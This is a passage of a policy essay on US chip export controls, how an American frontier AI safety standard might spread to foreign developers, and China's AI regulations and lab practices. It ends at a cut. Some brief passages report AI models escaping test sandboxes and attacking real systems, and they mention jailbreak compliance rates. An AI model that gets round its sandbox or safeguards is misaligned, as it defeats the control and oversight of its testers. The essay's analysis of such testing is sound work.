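Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American frontier after more than three years of chip controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that denying China chips failed and may have pushed it to build cheaper models that need fewer American parts. Supporters of the controls reply that the labs would otherwise be even closer, and point to Chinese executives who call the shortage of chips their main constraint. No one can observe what would have happened without the controls, but the executives' complaints are fairly good evidence that chips matter, since they have little to gain by exaggerating a weakness to their investors.

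Chinese chips are a limited substitute so far. China can't make enough advanced chips without ASML's best machines, and it struggles to produce the fast memory that AI chips need. More efficient training has helped Chinese labs more, as with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic counters that finding such improvements takes many experiments, which also require chips. Serving customers takes still more chips, so a small supply may be enough to train one strong model but not to sell it widely.

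The controls can also drive away buyers they were not meant to restrict. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on exporting American models could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that competitors quickly used the June order in their marketing. The day after the order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as a model anyone could download and run without fear of being cut off, and a Japanese lab advertised its own model as free from export-control risk. They also report that the share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

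Those figures do not show that fear caused the change. Zhipu could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, and most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came before the order. OpenRouter's users are mainly software developers who can switch models easily and care about price. The national AI programmes in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that the two writers cite had chosen Alibaba's Qwen as a base in 2025. Still, a government choosing a model for its tax office has good reason to ask whether Washington might switch it off. If such governments move to open models they run themselves, the US loses some leverage over the countries most likely to accept a conditional offer.

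China also has leverage, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American controls, and its commerce ministry promised further countermeasures after the November rule.

### What is left to offer

A supplier that already denies a lab everything has nothing left to withhold if the lab refuses a safety test. It could offer to lift some restrictions in return for compliance, but the lab would have to believe the offer. The US government banned exports of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, approved the H200 in December and tightened the rules on remote access eleven months later. A lab planning its next two years of training could not rely on a promise to supply chips for that long. The controls also exist partly because of concern about China's military, which a good result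 on a safety test would not remove.

Amodei has described a version of the offer that might come later, in which adversaries would be isolated until they are better off taking "the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review quotes this idea and predicts that its supporters will be disappointed. It argues that chip controls have blocked an international safety agreement, because no such agreement can work without China. That is somewhat overstated, since the US and Chinese governments had an AI dialogue by October 2026 with the controls still in place.

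The main reply is that denying access gains time even if it never makes foreign developers comply. Anthropic estimates that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they blocked smuggling, overseas training and distillation. It argues that a large lead would ease the pressure on labs to cut corners and strengthen Washington's position in talks with Beijing. Whether the pressure eases depends on how labs use the lead. The estimate is optimistic, since Anthropic puts the current lead at several months and the new rule on remote access has only just begun.

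A year's delay would still give software companies more time to patch vulnerabilities. But denying Chinese developers American technology does not give American testers access to Chinese models, so those models could arrive later and be just as unsafe.

The US could try to combine the two approaches by continuing to refuse Chinese labs chips while offering them metered cloud computing in return for testing. The labs value cloud access, judging by their use of data centres in South-East Asia and Tencent's reaction to losing them. But they might refuse to train models where American officials could watch, and Beijing might forbid it. Washington would also be helping them build better models. For now, the November rule works against such a deal because it restricts the form of access that would be easiest to offer conditionally and to withdraw.

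## When foreign developers adopt a standard that does not bind them

Companies sometimes follow a rule that nobody can enforce against them, because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. If this worked for frontier AI, as Hassabis hopes, an American standard could influence developers that American courts and export controls can't.

### How strict rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel called this pattern the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers that wanted to keep selling there paid for the research and the new production lines. Rivals without the technology could then undercut them elsewhere with cheaper, dirtier cars, so they lobbied for stricter limits in their other markets. Governments could agree with little difficulty because part of the industry already complied.

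The same thing happened between countries after the US Clean Air Act of 1970 demanded a 90% cut in emissions from new cars. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, recounts that Japan tightened its own rules soon afterwards and had them in force by 1978, five years before the United States, which kept postponing its own deadline. Germany and Britain, which also exported many cars, wanted Europe to copy the American limits. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed this, so Europe set more moderate limits.

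Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the argument to the European Union. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU can set rules for much of the world's business without negotiating with anyone. In the de facto Brussels effect, a company changes its product for Europe and then sells the same product everywhere. The de jure effect follows if the company persuades its own government to adopt the rule, or if the government copies it for other reasons. Companies would often prefer a looser rule, but they would lose more by giving up European customers than by complying.

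### Evidence from other fields

In one of Bradford's examples, the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, although both companies were American and US authorities had cleared the deal. She chose her examples to explain how the effect works, so they are little help in estimating how often it fails.

Statistical studies of car emissions mostly support Vogel. Saikawa analysed 129 countries over twenty years and concluded that governments adopted emission standards to keep their car industries competitive abroad. By 2009, 67 countries had such standards, including 36 developing ones. In *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2012) also found that developing countries tended to have stricter standards if they exported cars and parts to countries that had them.

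Other kinds of pollution give a different result. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what polluters in each American state spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". This is probably because much of that spending concerns factories. A car has to meet California's limits to be sold there, but a factory in Ohio can ship its goods to California however much it pollutes. Vogel himself, in an introduction with Robert Kagan to the later essay collection *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reported that countries' rules still differed, though there was also movement towards stricter ones.

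Companies can also respond differently to the same law. When the EU's privacy regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook offered some of the new privacy controls everywhere, but moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent, which put those users beyond the regulation's protection.

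A test of a finished AI model is like the limit on car exhaust, because the model itself has to pass. A rule about how a lab does its research is more like a rule about factories, and there is less reason to expect it to spread through trade.

### Would an American standard meet Bradford's conditions?

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for one government's rule to become a global one. The government needs a large market, the capacity to regulate it and a preference for strict rules. The rule must apply to something that cannot easily move away, and companies must find it impractical to make different versions for different markets.

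A country's influence over a foreign company depends on how much the company sells there relative to elsewhere. Bradford notes that an EU rule on recycling scrapped cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers built. A French or Korean lab with many American business customers is in the same position as those Korean carmakers, while a Chinese lab that earns most of its money at home is closer to the American carmakers. Washington has been weakening its leverage over Chinese labs, since every ban on their models in government or infrastructure reduces the American revenue they could lose by ignoring the standard.

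Regulatory capacity includes both expertise and the power to keep a product off the market. CAISI has some of the expertise but cannot exclude a model. Britain's AISI also tests models well, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that the UK lacks the EU's power to shape markets. Skilled testing is not enough to make a foreign developer adopt a standard if the developer can afford to lose the country's customers.

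The standard would also have to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect, or companies would already comply with it. At present it would not be, because the White House accord relies on companies to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), while the EU has binding duties. Hassabis's eventual requirement that models pass a test before release would be stricter than the EU AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks but not to wait for approval. Bradford adds that when two governments are each stricter on different points, a company that can't separate its markets may follow the strictest parts of both. A developer selling in the US and the EU could therefore face American testing and European documentation requirements.

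Customers are a better target for regulation than capital because they stay where they are. Bradford contrasts Europe's consumer rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American corporate-governance law passed after the Enron scandal. Scholars still dispute whether the act raised standards abroad or mainly drove foreign companies off American stock exchanges. A rule about offering a model to Americans targets customers, while a rule about training targets work that foreign labs already do abroad and that even American labs can move to some extent.

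### Which requirements carry over

Bradford's last condition, non-divisibility, matters most for AI. It is met when a company cannot separate its markets for legal reasons, as with the Honeywell merger, or for technical ones, or when separating them would cost too much. Estée Lauder, for example, uses a single safety standard for 95% of its production. The condition was not met for DVDs, which film distributors sold with different region codes, and it is not met for wages, which employers easily vary by country.

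Siegmann and Anderljung apply this to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) through what they call "early forking". A second version costs little if a rule affects something developers add at the end, but if it affects a basic feature they settle early, they have to run two development processes side by side.

Developers first pre-train a frontier model on a huge body of text, which is the expensive stage. A shorter stage then shapes the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, developers put filters around the model and decide who may use it. The usual requirements can be roughly sorted by these three stages.

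| Requirement | Does compliance for one market help the others? |
|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training | Yes. Every copy lacks it, and a second pre-training run would be very expensive |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Partly. The result is valid for the same weights anywhere, but the developer can still release a failed model elsewhere |
| Security of the weights | Mostly, if it covers every place that holds a copy. It has little value once the developer publishes them |
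| Refusal training | Usually, because one version is simpler. A developer can train a second version fairly cheaply |
| Incident reports | Partly. The company's system for detecting incidents helps everyone, but only the government that receives the report learns from it |
| Filters and checks on customers | No, unless the developer chooses to use them everywhere |

A developer can offer versions of a model with different safeguards without training a second model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 with stricter safeguards and Mythos 5 with looser ones. Anthropic divided them by type of access, but a developer could use the same method to give Americans the stricter version and everyone else the looser one.

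Separating users by nationality is harder, and Anthropic could not do it when the June export order required it. A rule based on a customer's location would have been much easier to apply, since a company can usually see roughly where a request comes from and where the bill goes. Bradford also warns that companies have a reason to remove technical obstacles to such divisions. If a strict American rule applied to filters, labs would have an incentive to make them easy to switch by country.

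When a developer trains a model to follow its home country's rules, those rules can also restrict foreign users who don't want them, until somebody retrains the model. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, and Americans who downloaded the weights got those refusals too. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version without them.

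What a US standard requires matters more than how much it regulates. Rules about pre-training would protect people in other countries even if their governments did nothing, but these rules are the hardest to verify from outside. Filters are easy to test, and regulators can demand quick changes to them, but users in other countries, such as Brazil, may never benefit.

### Europe's experience since 2022

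While the EU AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would sell some EU-compliant products worldwide, particularly among "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and tools for managing workers. They put high-risk systems at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They also thought developers might make general-purpose models compliant from the start, so that products built on those models would meet European rules by default. They expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, with China more likely to do so than the United States. They thought a "Washington Effect" was unlikely because they did not expect American rules to be stricter than European ones.

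Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. After the Act was adopted, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argued that the Brussels effect theory might overestimate the Act's influence.

The prediction about high-risk systems is still untested because the EU has postponed the main duties until December 2027. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar "high-impact" category and also requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, so some copying from the EU is plausible. The EU's influence on the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois is less clear. Those laws and the EU's Code of Practice both require safety frameworks, but several American labs had published such frameworks before either existed.

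The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the best evidence on frontier developers, because signing it is voluntary. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a French law firm's guide, the Commission has said that companies that do not sign will face stricter checks. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list.

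The list of signatories had shrunk slightly from the 26 companies in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), but it still included all the large developers named there. TechInformed had already noted in 2025 that no Chinese companies had signed. That year, xAI described parts of the Code as "overreach" and Meta called the Code too restrictive.

American labs signed the EU code of practice even though their government disliked it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Most of the labs evidently cared more about lighter scrutiny in a large market than about their government's objections.

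Signing the Code doesn't show that the labs changed anything outside Europe, or even within it. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, OpenAI explained how its existing safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. The Code may have shaped that work, or OpenAI may already have been doing most of what the Code required. A company can also treat Europe separately, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

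The response to a second European code, on labelling AI-generated content, shows that not all the refusals were objections to European codes in general. Companies can sign the code's developer and deployer sections separately (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang Ying, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that about 190 organisations signed, including Meta. Chinese model developers again did not sign, and the only Chinese signatory Zhang identifies is the computer maker Lenovo.

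Zhang thinks that signing to win European business might bring Chinese labs into conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced model weights abroad, but that staying out means higher compliance costs in Europe and no say in how its rules develop. The worry about weights seems exaggerated for this code, since a promise to label synthetic content does not require handing over weights. A simpler explanation for staying out is that European companies are using Chinese models anyway. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to a DeepSeek model.

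### The Seoul commitments

Chinese developers have signed international safety promises before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese start-ups 01.AI and MiniMax.

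Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it couldn't keep below that level.

By March 2025, the research organisation METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. They included Naver, G42 and the Canadian company Cohere, so foreign developers will sometimes do substantial work to keep a promise that no law enforces. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but neither had Mistral, Samsung or IBM, so companies outside China missed the deadline too.

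Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published details of the safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and neither company faced a penalty.

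The commitments probably spread the idea that a frontier developer should have a safety framework, but they did much less to make developers follow one. Because each company chose its own thresholds, a lab could comply while accepting risks that a US testing body would reject.

### Customers and insurers

A large customer can make meeting a standard a condition of its contract with a foreign developer, even if the government can't impose that standard by law. American banks, for example, often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how the supplier protects data. No statute requires foreign suppliers to have one, but many pay for it because they would otherwise lose the sale. A bank could similarly ask for a frontier model's test results, and a cloud company could ask for them before offering the model to its customers.

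This works best for risks that the customer would bear. A bank has good reason to worry about leaked account details, but it would not budget for a biological attack by another of the developer's users. Price also gives customers a reason to accept weaker safeguards, as Floxy's savings suggest. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Businesses kept adopting Chinese models after the report, though some may have added their own safeguards.

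Insurers have made private standards matter across borders. Marine insurers have relied on classification societies to inspect ships since the eighteenth century, and today an owner whose ship loses its classification can struggle to get insurance or cargo, wherever the ship is registered. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to cover a tested model or refuse to cover an untested one. It would usually have the most influence over the American business using the model, since a foreign developer with few American assets may not need liability cover in the United States.

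Insurers have been cautious so far. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. They have little loss history to price from, and a flaw in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance could still encourage ordinary security and record-keeping, but no insurer can cover the full cost of the catastrophes that concern Amodei and Hassabis.

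### Technical standards and borrowed approvals

A national rule can also become an international technical standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) includes both the American and the Chinese national standards bodies. Companies in either country can hire an auditor to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, its 2023 standard for managing AI systems. Earlier research that Saikawa cites found that ISO's environmental management standard spread to countries whose main export markets had already adopted it.

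ISO 42001 mainly concerns how a company organises its work, so a certified lab could still release a dangerous model if its procedures allowed it. ISO standards also commonly take about three years to write, while a cyber test can become too easy within months. ISO standards would be better suited to slow-changing matters, such as how to document a test and protect the evidence, while a testing body updates the tests. Enforcement would have to come from elsewhere. Brookings gives the example of rules against money laundering, where countries that fail to comply risk a blacklist that affects their access to finance.

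Governments that lack their own testers could also rely on American decisions, as many do with medicines. Even Britain, which has a strong drug regulator, has had a fast route since 2024 for medicines already approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or one of several other trusted regulators. The company submits the earlier assessment, and British officials check it, look for differences that matter locally, and can decide simpler cases in 60 days. Manufacturers have a strong reason to meet the FDA's requirements because one approval helps them sell in several countries.

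A small country could rely on American tests of frontier models in the same way it could rely on a foreign drug approval. It would need to confirm that the model on offer was the one the Americans had tested, which it could do by checking a digital fingerprint of the weights. But a drug stays chemically the same after approval, while a developer may update a model every few weeks and use different filters in different countries. The small country's government would also need to see the evidence that a model had passed, and the US government might want to keep the most dangerous findings secret.

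Governments will rely on another country's safety approvals only as long as they trust its regulator. Aviation authorities around the world had relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. After a second fatal crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again, and China waited about a year longer than the United States to lift its ban. An AI testing body could lose foreign governments' confidence just as quickly if it passed a model that was later involved in a serious attack.

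### Would Beijing refuse an American standard?

The most common objection is that China will reject any standard with an American label, and there is some evidence for it. Chinese companies sign voluntary rules, but they seem more comfortable when a Chinese organisation writes them. In July 2026, Baidu and other internet companies signed an industry association's pact on protecting personal data in AI agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). China also wants a larger role in international rules. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported the signing of an agreement on a global AI body a year later. A government that hopes to host an alternative has little reason to send its labs to the US government for approval.

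The label can't explain everything, because Chinese developers also stayed out of two European codes. China has adopted foreign rules when they suited its own plans. Saikawa interviewed Chinese car-industry managers, researchers and officials and found that manufacturers with cleaner technology had lobbied Beijing to adopt European emission standards. Beijing did so in 2000, despite strong opposition from other domestic firms, because it wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry. Chinese airlines have also flown Boeing aircraft for decades, after American officials certified them and Chinese officials added their own approval.

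In both cases China could use the foreign rule without giving a rival government access to its companies' secrets. But a frontier test run by American officials might expose a Chinese lab's best model and reveal weaknesses that American intelligence agencies could use. Beijing would have good reason to refuse such a test, even if the testing body had a neutral name and an office in Geneva.

Beijing would have much less reason to object if a Chinese lab ran a published American test on its own computers, or if a Chinese agency copied the test into its own standard. A US body could help by publishing its methods where that is safe, but some of the biological and cyber tests would have to stay secret. Carmakers had a commercial reason to ask Beijing for stricter rules. Chinese AI labs will have one only if they have already paid for safety work that their domestic competitors haven't.

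## What rules foreign rivals already face

Chinese labs have already spent money on some safety work because Chinese law requires it. A Chinese company must file with the government before offering a chatbot to the public, which US federal law does not require of American companies. Opponents of an American standard often overlook such rules and picture foreign rivals as unregulated. But most of the Chinese requirements address different risks from those an American frontier standard would test for.

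### How a model reaches the Chinese public

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have governed AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a government filing, and officials apply this requirement to practically every general-purpose chatbot.

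TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets out the details of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as supporting the assessment rule in the Interim Measures.

1. It samples each source of training data before collecting anything. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. It repeats the check after collection.

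2. It samples the whole training set. People read at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and there the figure is 98%.

3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

4. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. It asks another 300 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a lab can't pass by making its model avoid the subject of China.

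5. The company, or an assessor it hires, writes a report. If the company did the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report. The company submits it with the filing, and officials can run their own tests before accepting it.

A company that misses a requirement can still submit its report, but has to explain the failure. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

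The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with almost the same thresholds, took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft it. It also added regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret input can trigger, and rules for models that run on a user's own device. The regulator classes the standard as recommended, so departing from it doesn't in itself break the law. But officials use it when they review filings, which gives anyone launching a chatbot a strong reason to follow it. The standard's American translators say it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese labs compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

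### Which rules are binding

| Rule or document | Status | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Political content, consumer protection |
| TC260-003 (2024) and the national standard (2025) | Recommended, but used in filing | Political content, consumer protection, some cybersecurity |
| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Binding | Consumer protection |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment (2026) | Law, but no new duties for AI developers | Cybersecurity |
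| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy; a mandatory standard is in drafting | Cybersecurity, loss of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Not binding | All of these, including catastrophic risks |

The rules on content are the most detailed. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, and nine are forms of discrimination. A company's question bank needs at least 850 questions on these 17 risks but only 280 on the other 14, which include copyright, privacy and unreliable medical answers.

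Consumers get some useful protections. Providers need people's consent to train on their personal information, and must let users opt out of training on their conversations in about four clicks. The labelling rules require marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The cybersecurity duties mostly protect the service itself, for example by requiring code audits and separate computers for training models and serving customers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the amended Cybersecurity Law gives AI developers no new binding obligations.

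Catastrophic risks appear mainly in non-binding documents. TC260-003 contained one sentence telling providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 national standard omitted the sentence.

The AI Safety Governance Framework takes these dangers more seriously. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 edition accepted that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing loss of control. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced a third edition on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI could improve itself faster than people can predict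 or control, and includes an appendix on managing agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

China's foreign ministry described the new edition of the country's AI safety governance framework as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Writing about the previous edition, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that such documents may preview technical standards and possibly regulation. So far the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has been slow to move to regulation. After issuing its generative AI rules, it updated the framework annually rather than rushing out new binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

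Agents may be the exception. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. On 1 September, a senior CAC official warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's had done in July.

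### Overlap with an American frontier standard

The American column below draws on the three executives' plans and the state laws.

| Subject | American frontier standard | Chinese rules | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of what the model can do | A topic in the framework; no required test | None that binds |
| Cyberattacks | Tests of the model's skill at attacking | Checks on the provider's own systems | Slight |
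| Loss of control | Tests for deception and for getting round safeguards | Agent policy; mandatory standard in drafting | Some, probably growing |
| Automated AI research | Tests, in Amodei's plan | A warning in the 2026 framework | None that binds |
| Theft of model weights | Security around the model | General code audits and separate training computers | Partial |
| Incident reports | Reports on dangerous model behaviour | Reports on major cyber incidents | Partial |
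| Internal use | Risk assessments by the lab | Outside the filing rules | None |
| Political content | No test | Detailed tests | None |

Chinese and American tests would work differently even where they cover the same subjects. A Chinese assessor counts how often a model gives a forbidden answer. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate text, but it would be far too low for weapons, since one working recipe could be enough. An American tester would also want to know what a model can do with its refusals removed, which the Chinese standard doesn't cover.

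### Open weights, internal use and customers abroad

The Interim Measures do not apply to a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad, or to a model that it keeps for its own research. Publishing weights does not in itself count as a service to the public. A lab could therefore upload a model that no official had reviewed, or use one internally for months, without breaking these rules.

Most leading Chinese labs run a chatbot in China, so some version of their model goes through the assessment. Under TC260-003, companies that build a public service on another firm's model should choose one on file with the regulator. That gives developers a commercial reason to file, but only for the Chinese market.

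The political rules may have more effect abroad than the safety rules. Testers judge the model's own answers, before any outside filter changes them, so a developer has good reason to train political refusals into the weights. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that copies running abroad still reflect the approved training data even after someone removes the basic filters. The effect seems to vary a lot between models and languages. When CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

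Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of AI models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) says officials met with AI companies in the summer to discuss export limits or licences, possibly covering open-weight models too. Proposed export controls followed in October. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may regulate open models in tiers to balance their risks. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about safety or fear of losing technology. The motive matters because a rule designed to protect technology might block a safe model and still allow a dangerous one that rivals already have.

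### What Chinese developers do in practice

Leading American labs have published much more than Chinese companies about how they manage catastrophic risks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published and updated fuller safety frameworks, though it criticises some for lacking numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. No Chinese company is on that list, not even those that signed the Seoul commitments.

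The clearest Chinese exception is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute. In July 2025 it worked with the safety group Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks, along with the results of its own risk tests. This shows that a Chinese institution can publish such work, but the lab is not one of the companies whose models compete most closely with American ones.

Chinese companies have also made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these did not ask companies to name a level of risk at which they would hold a model back (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

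Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks but that DeepSeek was missing from it. Neither version carries a legal penalty.

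It is harder to know how much testing the companies do before a release. An unnamed source said in 2025 that DeepSeek privately checks its models for dangerous capabilities. But DeepSeek published no safety tests when it released the weights of its V3.2 model that year. Private tests may be good, but foreign governments and customers cannot check them.

There were more signs of caution in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and ByteDance created a safety department. CAICT has started to include frontier risks in its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Test results so far are less reassuring. Most coding models tested by a state-affiliated think tank lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. In August,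 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the sandbox in a test by Britain's AISI, although American models have done similar things.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In that evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with far more malicious requests than the American models did. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions when working as an agent. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

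DeepSeek offers its chatbot publicly in China, so the content rules there evidently did little to make its models resist misuse. The comparison with American models is not entirely even, because American companies can add filters to the models they host. Including an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in the American group makes it somewhat fairer.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI also found that it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had.

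In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from school testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The difference between the two scores determines the model's chance of solving the task. V4 Pro's ability score was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times as high.

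CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested two months. CAISI has the better case, because it fixed its benchmarks before seeing the results and used two private sets of tasks. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. But outsiders can't repeat the private tests, and a single score hides a lot of variation. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests but got less than half of GPT-5.5's score on hacking. CAISI had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

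The cost comparison is weaker. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but CAISI compared it with only one American model and counted only the tasks that both solved. Neither the Kimi nor the V4 Pro evaluation reported how well the model refused dangerous requests, so they can't show whether Chinese safeguards have improved since September 2025.

CAISI's position in the Commerce Department also makes its results easier for foreigners to dismiss. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the first report with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) connects the report to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had called for such evaluations.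 A government in Asia or Africa would have good reason to want a second tester, even though none of this makes the numbers wrong.

### Mistral under European law

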